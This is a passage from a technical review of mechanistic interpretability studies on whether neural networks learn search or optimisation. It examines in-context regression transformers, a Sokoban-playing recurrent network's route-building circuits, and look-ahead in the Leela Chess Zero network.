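$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{l=1}^{M} e^{-E_l/2\sigma^2}}\; w^{(i)}$$

$E_i$ is the total squared error of task $i$ on the prompt's examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The generalising predictor assumes only that the weights come from the same bell curve as the training tasks. Its formula is known as ridge regression:

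$$\hat{w}_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here each row of $X$ is one example's input. This is least squares with a pull towards zero, which matters less as examples accumulate.

Suppose there are two training tasks, "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, as in the experiments. A prompt uses a new rule, "multiply by 3". After the example (1, 3), the memorising predictor estimates the multiplier as 2.01 and the generalising predictor estimates it as 2.40. After a second example, (2, 6), the estimates are 2.00 and 2.86. Further examples only move the memorising predictor's estimate closer to 2, which is the wrong rule. The memorising predictor does better on a training task. Given the single example (1, 2), it estimates 2.00, while the generalising predictor estimates 1.60.

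With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' transformers behaved like the memorising predictor, doing well on the training tasks but badly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards the generalising predictor. The effect of extra training prompts per task reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, extra prompts moved the network towards memorising, and above it, towards generalising. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, while more or wider layers raised it. Networks above the threshold scored slightly worse on their training data than perfect memorisation would have.

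Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but it becomes more complex with every task it stores. Training favours the simpler predictor at first, and the better fit counts for more as data accumulates. This explains why, at intermediate numbers of tasks, networks first generalise and later switch to memorising, the opposite order from grokking. A copy of the network saved halfway through training could therefore pass a test on new tasks that the finished network fails.

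Their model treats the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, and calculates the weight from the number of tasks and the length of training. After fitting only three numbers, they predicted a transformer's outputs almost perfectly throughout training in three kinds of task, including under conditions they had not used for the fitting. They did not examine the network's parameters, so the model's success does not establish that the network contains two separate mechanisms.

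### Separate circuits for remembered and new tasks

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, did examine the networks' internal workings, using a different task. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from $K$ fixed Markov chains with ten states each. A Markov chain moves between states at random, and the chances of each next state depend only on the present one. A network can generalise by counting which states have followed the present one so far in the prompt. It can also memorise, by recognising which training chain produced the sequence and retrieving that chain's probabilities, which takes a shorter sequence than counting does.

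Ablating internal connections one at a time revealed different mechanisms in the generalising and memorising networks. In the generalising networks, the first attention layer recorded at each position which state came before it. The second found earlier occurrences of the current state and read off the states that followed them. This arrangement is called an induction head. The memorising networks instead summarised the whole sequence in a representation of the chain, which later layers used to recover the chain's stored probabilities. Networks cut down to these circuits, with minor alterations, kept much of their performance.

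Gibson and colleagues found evidence of two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower threshold, the memorising circuit forms first. Between the two, the network generalises for a while and then memorises, as Wurgaft and colleagues describe. Above the higher threshold, the network keeps generalising, apparently because the memorising circuit cannot reliably encode and retrieve that many chains.

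For these networks, the difference in behaviour on new chains reflects a difference in mechanism. In a simplified model, however, the circuit used for memorising could also generalise perfectly under some choices of architecture, so success on new chains would not by itself identify the circuit.

This comparison is between stored knowledge and a compact algorithm, and it does not clearly involve search. A network that literally computed the memorising predictor's formula would come close to searching, because it would score every stored task against the examples and favour the best. But the circuit that Gibson and colleagues traced builds one summary of the sequence rather than going through the chains in turn.

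### Regression on unfamiliar inputs

A network above the diversity threshold can solve new tasks of the kind it trained on, so a harder test is to change the kind of input. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained a transformer on inputs of 20 numbers that varied in only ten directions, then tested it on inputs in the other ten. Least squares works equally well there because it uses only the examples in the prompt, but the transformer's error was far higher. When they mixed familiar and unfamiliar directions, the transformer's error rose gradually with the unfamiliar share and did not match the error least squares would make if it ignored the unfamiliar part.

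Even on familiar inputs, once there were more than enough examples to determine the weights, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares. Similarly, Liu, Grogan and colleagues report in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that the squared error of their transformers stopped improving at about $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. They traced part of this limit to multiplication, which the networks could not learn to do precisely.

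Similar failures occur when other things change. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) kept the inputs the same but changed the range of the outputs. A 12-layer transformer then performed much worse than gradient descent, while a different architecture, applied repeatedly like the steps of an algorithm, had an error 10,000 times smaller. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a "cliff" in accuracy on polynomials, even though the examples fully determined the right answer.

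Hill and colleagues conclude that transformers do not implement least squares, gradient descent or similar rules. This follows for rules that treat all directions alike, but a transformer could still run an optimiser with learned parts that work only on inputs like those it was trained on. The network had no training on inputs in the ten missing directions, and von Oswald and colleagues' layer, which did perform a gradient step, also broke down outside its training range. A sharper test would compare how a network fails with how the algorithm it is thought to run fails.

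*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) describes experiments that altered the examples in a prompt to force a chosen wrong prediction. If a transformer runs least squares, the same altered prompt should produce the same wrong prediction from both. Their predictions differed more as the chosen answer became more unusual, and the gap was larger when the prompt was designed to mislead the transformer rather than least squares. So these transformers had weaknesses that least squares lacks.

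Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, worked out the error for a single softmax attention layer whose inputs come from a fixed set of directions. The error depends on how the test directions overlap with the training ones. With no overlap, the layer does no better than random guessing. Small shifts raise the error little, but some rearrangements within the space spanned by the training directions can raise it as much as moving outside that space.

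Broader training can prevent some of these failures. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) represented each task as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a chosen one. Transformers trained within a small angle failed on tasks beyond it, while those trained within about 120 degrees or more did well on every direction, including the opposite of the chosen one. Noisy outputs raised the required angle to about 135 degrees. When the prompt held few examples, the transformers trained within a small angle beat least squares on familiar tasks.

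The network did generalise beyond its training tasks, but in ten dimensions about 94 per cent of all directions lie within 120 degrees of any given one. The network therefore extended its method only to the remaining 6 per cent. The tasks also still varied along the same ten dimensions, whereas Hill and colleagues removed half of the dimensions.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general-purpose models, cites Hill and colleagues' result as a counterexample to the idea that good in-context regression proves a network has learned a general procedure. That seems right, but Goddard and colleagues found that a network can learn something close to a general procedure, depending on the range of its training tasks. Good scores on familiar tasks do not show whether it has.

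### From regression to language models

Large language models differ from these transformers in ways that matter to the argument. They are trained on ordinary text, which, as Raventós and colleagues note, contains very few examples laid out like an in-context learning prompt. Their attention layers also use the softmax, and von Oswald and colleagues found that their transformers matched gradient descent less closely when they put the softmax back. They expected their account to explain only a limited part of a complex process. A language model that translates "dog" after two examples may just be identifying a task it learned in training, as the memorising predictor does.

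Some work on language models describes the effect of the prompt as an update to the model's weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning without training* that, for a transformer block, reading a prompt has exactly the same effect on the output as removing the prompt and adding a particular simple matrix to one set of weights. The model reaches this output by a different computation and, as they stress, never carries out the update.

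Their updates can also be written as gradient descent, but this is less informative than it sounds. Suppose the weights go through any sequence of changes, $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$, whatever caused it. For a step size $h$, we can define the "loss"

$$L_i(W) = -\frac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{tr}(G_i^\top W)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(G_i^\top W)$ multiplies the matching entries of $G_i$ and $W$ and adds up the results. The gradient of this loss is $-G_i/h$, so one step of gradient descent on it adds exactly $G_i$. Dherin and colleagues point this out themselves, and note that their result holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network. An untrained network has not learned an optimiser, so a description that fits it equally well cannot show that a trained one has. Evidence for an optimiser has to identify an objective that the network reduces and that has something to do with the task. For linear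 attention on regression problems, Dherin and colleagues show that suitable weights do give one step of least squares, which agrees with von Oswald and colleagues' construction. For language models with softmax attention, the exact equivalence is missing.

### Is a gradient step a search?

Von Oswald and colleagues say that their trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", or learned optimisers. These networks match the idea of direct optimisation because they fit a new rule to each prompt. It is less clear that they search, because searching also requires comparing candidates.

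The single-layer case is the weakest example of an optimiser, and by the definitions used here it is a compact algorithm. Once the algebra is simplified, the layer computes only a weighted sum of the example outputs. It starts from zero, so it has no earlier attempt to evaluate. Someone who found this layer without knowing the derivation would probably say it averages over similar examples.

The case for calling this search is stronger when the transformer has more layers. After the first layer, each example's position holds the current rule's error on that example, and the next layer uses these errors to adjust the rule. The network is therefore evaluating the rule against a criterion. But it holds only one candidate at a time and moves to the next without checking that it is better. In the doubled example, the second step replaces a prediction of 24 with one of −48, even though the new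 rule fits the examples much worse. Huang and colleagues' transformer writes its steps out, which allows more of them but doesn't add a comparison between candidates.

A small change to the algorithm would turn it into search. Suppose the network tried step sizes of 0.4 and 0.1, measured how well each resulting rule fitted the examples, and kept the better one. On the doubled examples, the two steps give the rules "multiply by 8" and "multiply by 2". The second rule fits perfectly, so the network would answer 6 even though the 0.4 step no longer suits the inputs. On the original examples, it would keep the 0.4 step and also answer 6. The mechanisms researchers have so far identified in trained regression transformers do not include such a comparison.

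## Do game-playing networks learn to plan, and do their plans extend to new puzzles?

The regression transformers improve a single answer step by step without comparing it with alternatives. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban comes closer to search, and researchers have traced much of its method to individual weights.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The training levels are ten squares by ten, including the border wall, and have four boxes and four targets. The network is rewarded for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and receives a small penalty for every step.

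Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). It is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one move to the next. The memory has three layers, each made of 32 grids called channels. Each channel has the same layout as the board, with one position for every square. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times. Its designers gave it no model of what each move does and no search procedure, and it learned from reward alone.

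Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, reasoning that an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to think. Their network did all three. After training on 900,000 levels, it solved 99 per cent of new levels of the same kind, while an agent with a built-in component for simulating future moves solved 84 per cent. When they trained it on only 10,000 levels, its solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller, one-layer version. The network had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. Its performance on harder levels rose by about 5 per cent when the agent was held still for up to ten steps at the start while the network kept computing.

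The test levels were new, so the network can't have been looking up whole solutions. But a network using good heuristics or a compact algorithm might also have passed these tests. Guez and colleagues knew that their tests didn't show which mechanism the network used, and they asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Researchers had to examine the network's internals to tell search from heuristics.

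### Probes, plans and interventions

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained and examined their own copy of the network. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. This requires less than search does, because an agent could meet the definition by forming one plan, finding a fault and repairing it, without comparing alternatives.

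The first step was to train probes to predict future moves at each square. One probe predicted which way a box would next leave the square, if any box ever would, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. They did far better than probes that received the board itself, which suggests that the network had already worked out the future moves. Adding the numbers for the eight surrounding squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store each future move at the square where it will happen. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) that a similar probe, trained on another copy of the network, predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead.

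For the second step, Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board and watched them change as the network computed. Chains of arrows grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, until they met. Some chains then changed route. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few passes later, they led the box along a longer route. In another level, two chains led to the same target until one switched to a different one.

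The researchers also altered levels during play. When they put a wall across a planned route, the new arrows led around it in all five of the examples they present. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows followed the shortcut in three examples but not in two others. All these levels were handmade, and readers have to judge by eye whether a change in the arrows amounts to evaluating a plan.

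A test with corridors gives firmer evidence. Each level had a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another target at the entrance with a box beside it. Pushing the nearer box onto the nearer target brings an immediate reward, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level impossible. The agent solved at least half of the 80 levels with no extra thinking steps when the corridor had length 2, but needed one extra step at length 6, two at length 10 and three at length 14. This would be expected if a chain of arrows had to grow back from the far end before it could affect the first push. A simple rule against blocking corridors would not explain why longer corridors took more time.

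The third step was to change the plan and see whether behaviour followed. Each prediction a probe can make has its own list of 32 weights, $w$. Adding this list to the activations $g$ at a square,

$$g' = g + w$$

pushes the network towards representing that move there. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short path and a single arrow at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent then took the long path and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases. With random weights of similar size, it did so in 28 to 34 per cent.

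Diverting a box onto a longer route was harder. It worked in 56, 73 and 81 per cent of cases in the three layers, compared with 32, 31 and 4 per cent with random weights. The represented plan therefore affects what the agent does. These interventions do not show how the network forms a plan, or whether it chooses between several.

### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) answered much of that question by examining the weights of the network from the 2024 paper. They no longer needed probes, because individual channels hold the plan. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. They counted 59 of these "path channels" among the network's 96 channels. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross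 the same square in different directions at different times.

To test how much the path channels matter, the researchers erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, but let the network recompute them from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Part of this difference arises because there are more path channels, so the researchers also erased the stored information in a random 37 of them. This lowered the solve rate by 41.3 per cent, about four times as much as for the 37 non-path channels.

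They also edited the channels at 10,000 moments of play, and measured how often this could make the agent take a different move of their choosing:

| What the researchers edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Both of these | 88.1 |
| Channels marking the next move at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Channels passing the next move to the output | 99.7 |
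| Box movement, using the 2024 probe | 82.5 |
| Agent movement, using the 2024 probe | 20.7 |

The box-movement score is better evidence than the two near-perfect scores that the network acts on a longer plan, because the channels with near-perfect scores only pass on a move the network has already chosen. Including moments when the agent was pushing a box lowered the score for the agent-movement channels, which matter only when it is not pushing one.

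The network builds its routes with kernels, which are small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from its old value and those of its neighbours. One set of kernels starts route segments by activating path channels next to boxes and targets. Plan-extension kernels then lengthen these segments. Suppose a box is in column 1 of an empty corridor and its target is in column 6, so the box has to leave columns 1 to 5 towards the right. In an idealised version of the process, the "box right" channel starts with activity in columns 1 and 5. One round of extension adds column 2, working forward from the box, and column 4, working backward from the target. A second round adds column 3 and completes the route.

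Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. They are weaker than the kernels that extend a route straight ahead, so routes tend to turn only when something blocks them.

A route that reaches a wall picks up a negative value there. The same kernels that extend routes carry the negative value back along the path and erase it step by step. In one level, a route growing back from a target went up at a junction, turned and hit a wall. The negative value spread back and weakened the upward branch, and a sideways branch grew in its place and led to the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated this change at many places where a plan had faded beside a negative value. It stopped the fading in 85 per cent of cases in the channels for distant moves, and in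 49 per cent in the channels for imminent moves.

The last part of the mechanism chooses between routes. Path channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so the strongest remains and the others fade. Taufeeque and colleagues call this winner-takes-all selection. A simplified formula for a channel's new activation $h$ shows how it works:

$$h \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j)$$

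The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying square by square, and $\mu$ is a constant. The network uses kernels to compute $i$, $j$ and $o$ from the board and its earlier activations. Since $j$ lies between 0 and 1, it acts as a switch. Strong activity for "right" pushes the $j$ for "down" towards 0, which largely turns "down" off. The factor $o$ can be negative, which is how walls put negative values into a route. The formula leaves out part of the network's memory, and replacing that part with its average lowered performance by 21 per cent.

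In a level with two equally good routes, right then down or down then right, both were active at first, but the one with slightly stronger activation soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run.

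### Extra thinking time

If routes grow a few squares at a time, the network should do better when it can compute for longer before moving. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps of thinking raised the solve rate by 4.7 per cent on medium-difficulty levels (those that a smaller trained network had failed ten times). The benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. On levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. The extra steps let it extend its plan far enough to avoid the premature push.

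The agent had also learned to gain time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first five steps of a level, although every step reduced its reward. During these circles, its represented plan improved about 60 per cent faster than at comparable moments. Six forced thinking steps eliminated about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking, they often stood still instead.

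More time did not always help. The agent solved one level with up to 16 extra steps but failed it with 32 or more. It also did not reliably take longer on levels where A\*, a standard search algorithm that extends the most promising partial routes first, had to examine more positions. This is evidence against the network running something like A\*, but it could still be using another kind of search.

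### A network without memory

In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the recurrent network with a ResNet they trained, which had similar success on familiar puzzles. A ResNet passes information through a long series of layers but keeps no memory between moves, so it can't use extra thinking steps. A probe could predict future box moves from the ResNet about as well as from the recurrent network, and these predictions improved through the ResNet's early layers.

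The recurrent network learned faster, but its earlier versions can be paired with later versions of the ResNet that solved the same share of ordinary levels:

| Network and steps of training | Ordinary levels solved (%) | Medium levels solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, 100 million | 95.4 | 47.9 |
| ResNet, 1 billion | 95.4 | 50.0 |
| Recurrent, 500 million | 97.9 | 66.6 |
| ResNet, 2 billion | 97.9 | 59.4 |

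The ResNet did slightly better on medium levels in the first pair, and the recurrent network did better in the second. The researchers concluded that, across many saved versions, networks with similar scores on easier levels also had similar scores on harder ones. Networks with equal scores may still solve different levels or make different moves. Both networks represent plans, so the comparison is between two ways of producing a plan, not between search and lookup. The results suggest that a visible process of improving a plan over time gives no large, consistent advantage on harder puzzles when performance on easier ones is equal.

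### Larger boards

Boards larger than ten by ten are a harder test of whether the network learned a general method. The complete network cannot play on them because its final stage accepts only the original size, but the layers that build the plan can run on any size because the same kernels apply at every square. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the final stage with a simple rule that takes the next move from the path-building layers. On medium-difficulty levels of the original size, this rule predicted the original network's move 77.9 per cent of the time, so the replacement probably causes some failures.

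The network solved some much larger puzzles from a public collection without any change to its kernels. It solved 64 of the 484 levels in which both sides were longer than ten squares, or 13 per cent. The largest had nearly four times the area of a training level. On levels no larger than those in training, it solved 221 of 486, or 45 per cent. The sets also varied in difficulty, so size alone does not explain the difference. The network solved 14 of 19 large levels in an easy set called Sokoban Jr. 1, but none of 50 in the set called Sokoban.

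Zigzag levels isolate the effect of distance. The agent has to move boxes through a series of long lanes, along a route that is easy for a person to see. The network solved these levels up to 15 by 15 but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however much thinking time it had. Breadth-first search would eventually have found the route.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the cause in 2025. A route's activation fades as the route gets longer, and on a large board the plan could not extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. Boxes and targets were never far enough apart in training for this to matter much. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, without retraining the network, it could solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and a 40 by 40 version of the level with the dead end. The unmodified network could solve that level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30.

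The paper is inconsistent about the 40 by 40 result. Its main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix attributes the result to 1.2 and shows that with 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop while activity elsewhere became chaotic. A simple calculation with invented figures suggests why the factor might need to be neither too small nor too large. Suppose each extension preserves 80 per cent of a route's strength. After 30 squares, only $0.8^{30}$, about 0.1 per cent, is left. Multiplying by 1.2 at each extension raises the share preserved to 96 per cent, which leaves 29 per cent after 30 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112 per cent, so activity grows with distance and negative values may no longer be able to erase a bad route. The real network limits its activations, so this is only a rough picture.

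The network had therefore learned a way of building routes that extends well beyond its training boards, but the strength it used was suited to the distances on those boards. Similarly, the regression transformers had a step size suited to their training inputs. The successful repair is direct evidence that the Sokoban network had not merely stored answers, because multiplying some weights by a constant could hardly have supplied solutions to new levels.

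### The claim that it is a learned optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is a learned optimiser. They also call it "agentic" because it acts in an environment, whereas the regression transformers only make predictions. In their account, the network searches by growing and pruning routes, and activation strength is its internal measure of value. Targets contribute positive values, obstacles contribute negative ones, and the winner-takes-all mechanism selects the stronger route.

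This internal measure differs from the reward used in training, which deducts 0.1 points for each step. A longer route should therefore have a lower value, but the strength of a path does not include this penalty. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route connects first and then suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this by placing two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both stopped two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route because it arrived with stronger activation. When the longer route stopped three squares short and the shorter one stopped two squares short, the network chose the shorter route.

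The researchers call this mismatch benign because the shorter route usually connects first on ordinary levels, so leaving out the penalty makes little difference. The experiment worked only because they had planted partly built routes. It shows that the network's internal criterion differs from the training objective, but it does not show the network competently pursuing a wrong goal in a new situation. The network does account for the penalty in a separate output, which estimates future reward. That reward falls with each step, and the researchers think the output probably estimates it by counting active squares in the path channels.

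For a single box, the network holds two candidate routes at once, and the stronger one wins. This later discovery weakens the group's 2024 conclusion that the network did not search, which Taufeeque and colleagues reached with low confidence because they could not find a value for each plan. Breadth-first search also spreads outwards and takes the first route to arrive, so the spread of the network's routes through a grid is no reason to deny that it searches.

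The criterion is crude, however. The competition compares the strengths of directions at a square, not the predicted results of whole solutions. Those strengths depend partly on how straight a route is and on a built-in bias toward some directions.

Heuristics might also account for the decisions that make Sokoban harder than solving a maze, such as which box to move first and which target each box should go to. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. In one level from the 2024 paper, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target until time runs out. When the researchers tried to make the network push a box where it would obviously get trapped, the network tended not to, but it could have been either predicting the consequences or following a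 learned rule about walls.

There is therefore good evidence that the network searches for routes for individual boxes, but much weaker evidence that it searches over complete solutions. To show that it does, researchers would need to find that the network represents two different orders for moving the boxes at the same time, then show that changing the value it assigns to one changes which order the agent follows.

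## Does a chess network's look-ahead decide its move?

When researchers edited the plan inside the Sokoban network, its moves usually changed to match. The network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero also represents future moves and uses them when choosing its current move. But in thousands of puzzles, it ranks the winning move first partway through its computation and then plays a different move.

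Leela Chess Zero (Leela) works like AlphaZero. Training pushes the policy's probability for each move towards that move's share of the tree search's visits, so a move that received 600 of 800 visits has a target of 75 per cent. The policy therefore learns to predict how the search would distribute its visits, and it can play without a tree search by choosing its most probable move after a single pass through the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Leela reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess this way.

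Training of this kind does not settle whether the policy looks ahead.

### Future moves inside the network

Jenner and colleagues studied a 15-layer Leela transformer with about 100 million parameters. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which let the researchers examine what it stores at a particular square. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best continuation. They discarded the puzzles that a weaker Leela network could solve, because simple heuristics might be enough for those, and the ones that the 15-layer network got wrong. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

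In one puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight move only makes sense because of the rook move that follows. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

To test this, the researchers made a slightly altered version of each board, for example by removing a piece. They chose alterations that greatly changed Leela's preference for the correct move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered board into a run on the original board, one square at a time. They measured the effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct first move. In layer 10, replacing the activations at the follow-up's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability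 from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55, which would take a probability from 50 to 37 per cent.

A transformer passes information between squares through its attention heads. Jenner and colleagues found one head in layer 12 that often carries information from the follow-up's destination back to the first move's destination. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

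Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. The researchers took puzzles whose best line continued beyond the follow-up, and blocked the heads for the piece making the follow-up from carrying information out of the square where it lands. This lowered the log odds of the first move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces in the same way had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads partly to work out what a piece could do after a future move.

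A probe correctly identified the destination of the follow-up move in 92 per cent of puzzles. The same kind of probe was right in only 15 per cent when applied to a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead, because the future move can be read from the network and changing the activations at that move's destination square affects the network's current choice. However, Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle and say they did not test whether the network compares different lines, so they did not show that it searches. They also selected difficult puzzles that the network solved, so their results do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions or what happens when it gets a puzzle wrong.

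### Longer and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines. The follow-up is the third move, counting both players' turns. Cruz also found information in the network about the fifth and seventh moves, but the probe was less accurate for later moves, and the seventh seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

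The mechanism depends on the kind of position. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's next move goes to a different square. It responds to this pattern both at the start of a line and later in it, so the network appears to reuse one mechanism at different distances. This head also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in lines that do not.

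Cruz also tested alternative lines, using 609 puzzles in which the network gave roughly equal probabilities to two good first moves, each with its own follow-up. Disrupting the activations at one line's follow-up square often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move.

This comes closer to showing search, since the network represents two candidate lines and both affect its choice. But the probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so anything that lowers one move's probability raises the others. The result would look the same if each line only added support to its own first move and the network never evaluated where the lines led. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. They support a comparison between look-ahead and heuristics that use only the current position, but provide no evidence about lookup.

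### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked what happens to a solution after a chess network finds it. Each layer of the network adds to a running set of activations, and a final stage turns the total into move probabilities. Sandmann and colleagues zeroed the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passed the remaining total to the final stage. This gives a full ranking of moves for every layer without extra training.

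The rankings are meaningful enough to play chess with. In a tournament between the layers (numbered from 0), play based on layer 5 earned a rating of 993, layer 10 earned 1,082, and layer 13, the second to last, earned 1,670. The complete network earned 2,268, so the later layers greatly improve the network's play on average.

On some puzzles they make it worse. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move ranks top at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In one of them, Black can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen:

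| Reading taken after | Queen captures on f1 (%) | Queen retreats to c8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| Layer 11 | 60.3 | 0.1 |
| Layer 12 | 88.3 | 0.1 |
| Layer 13 | 30.6 | 2.4 |
| Final layer | 5.8 | 37.0 |

The network plays the retreat, which loses.

They applied Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficulty and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played. So the network could finish all of these combinations if someone else played the first move.

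In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player at some point has less material than at the start. In 68.3 per cent, the network plays a quiet move instead. The share of sacrifices is high partly because the puzzles were selected as ones that a weaker network fails to solve, and sacrifices are common in such puzzles. In a sample of 10,000 puzzles without that filter, 57 per cent of forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, against 26 per cent of solved ones.

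Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The follow-up's destination again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified the follow-up in up to 79 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In the example above, cutting the single connection in layer 12 lowered the probability of the winning capture from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, so look-ahead was still making that move more likely even though the network did not select it.

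### Steering against safe play

Since the network tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. They measured it with scoring terms from the 2016 version of Stockfish, such as the safety of the player's own king or the threats the opponent is making. For a scoring term $c$, the preference of layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

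where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the layer gives to move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move changes the score. Suppose a quiet move improves king safety by 40 points and an attacking move reduces it by 60. A layer that gives them 30 and 70 per cent has a preference of −30, while one that gives them 80 and 20 per cent has a preference of +20. Across 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the late layers shifted in this direction, towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

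To find out whether this preference causes the wrong answers, the researchers changed the activations $h$ at every square:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,v$$

Here $v$ is the direction that most increases the chosen preference, $\bar{n}$ is the average size of the layer's activations, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ weakens the preference. They calculated $v$ from ordinary games, not from puzzles.

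The best setting, $\alpha = -0.5$ at layer 13, made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. On the sample of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6 to about 92.5 per cent. Random directions helped much less. With the same setting, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting.

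### Other explanations

Some of the puzzles solved midway through the network could have been solved by luck. Each puzzle provides more than a dozen readings before the final output, and early layers tend to favour captures, which are often correct in these puzzles. The winning capture in the example already had 46 per cent after the first layer, probably because it was a capture and not because the network had found the checkmate.

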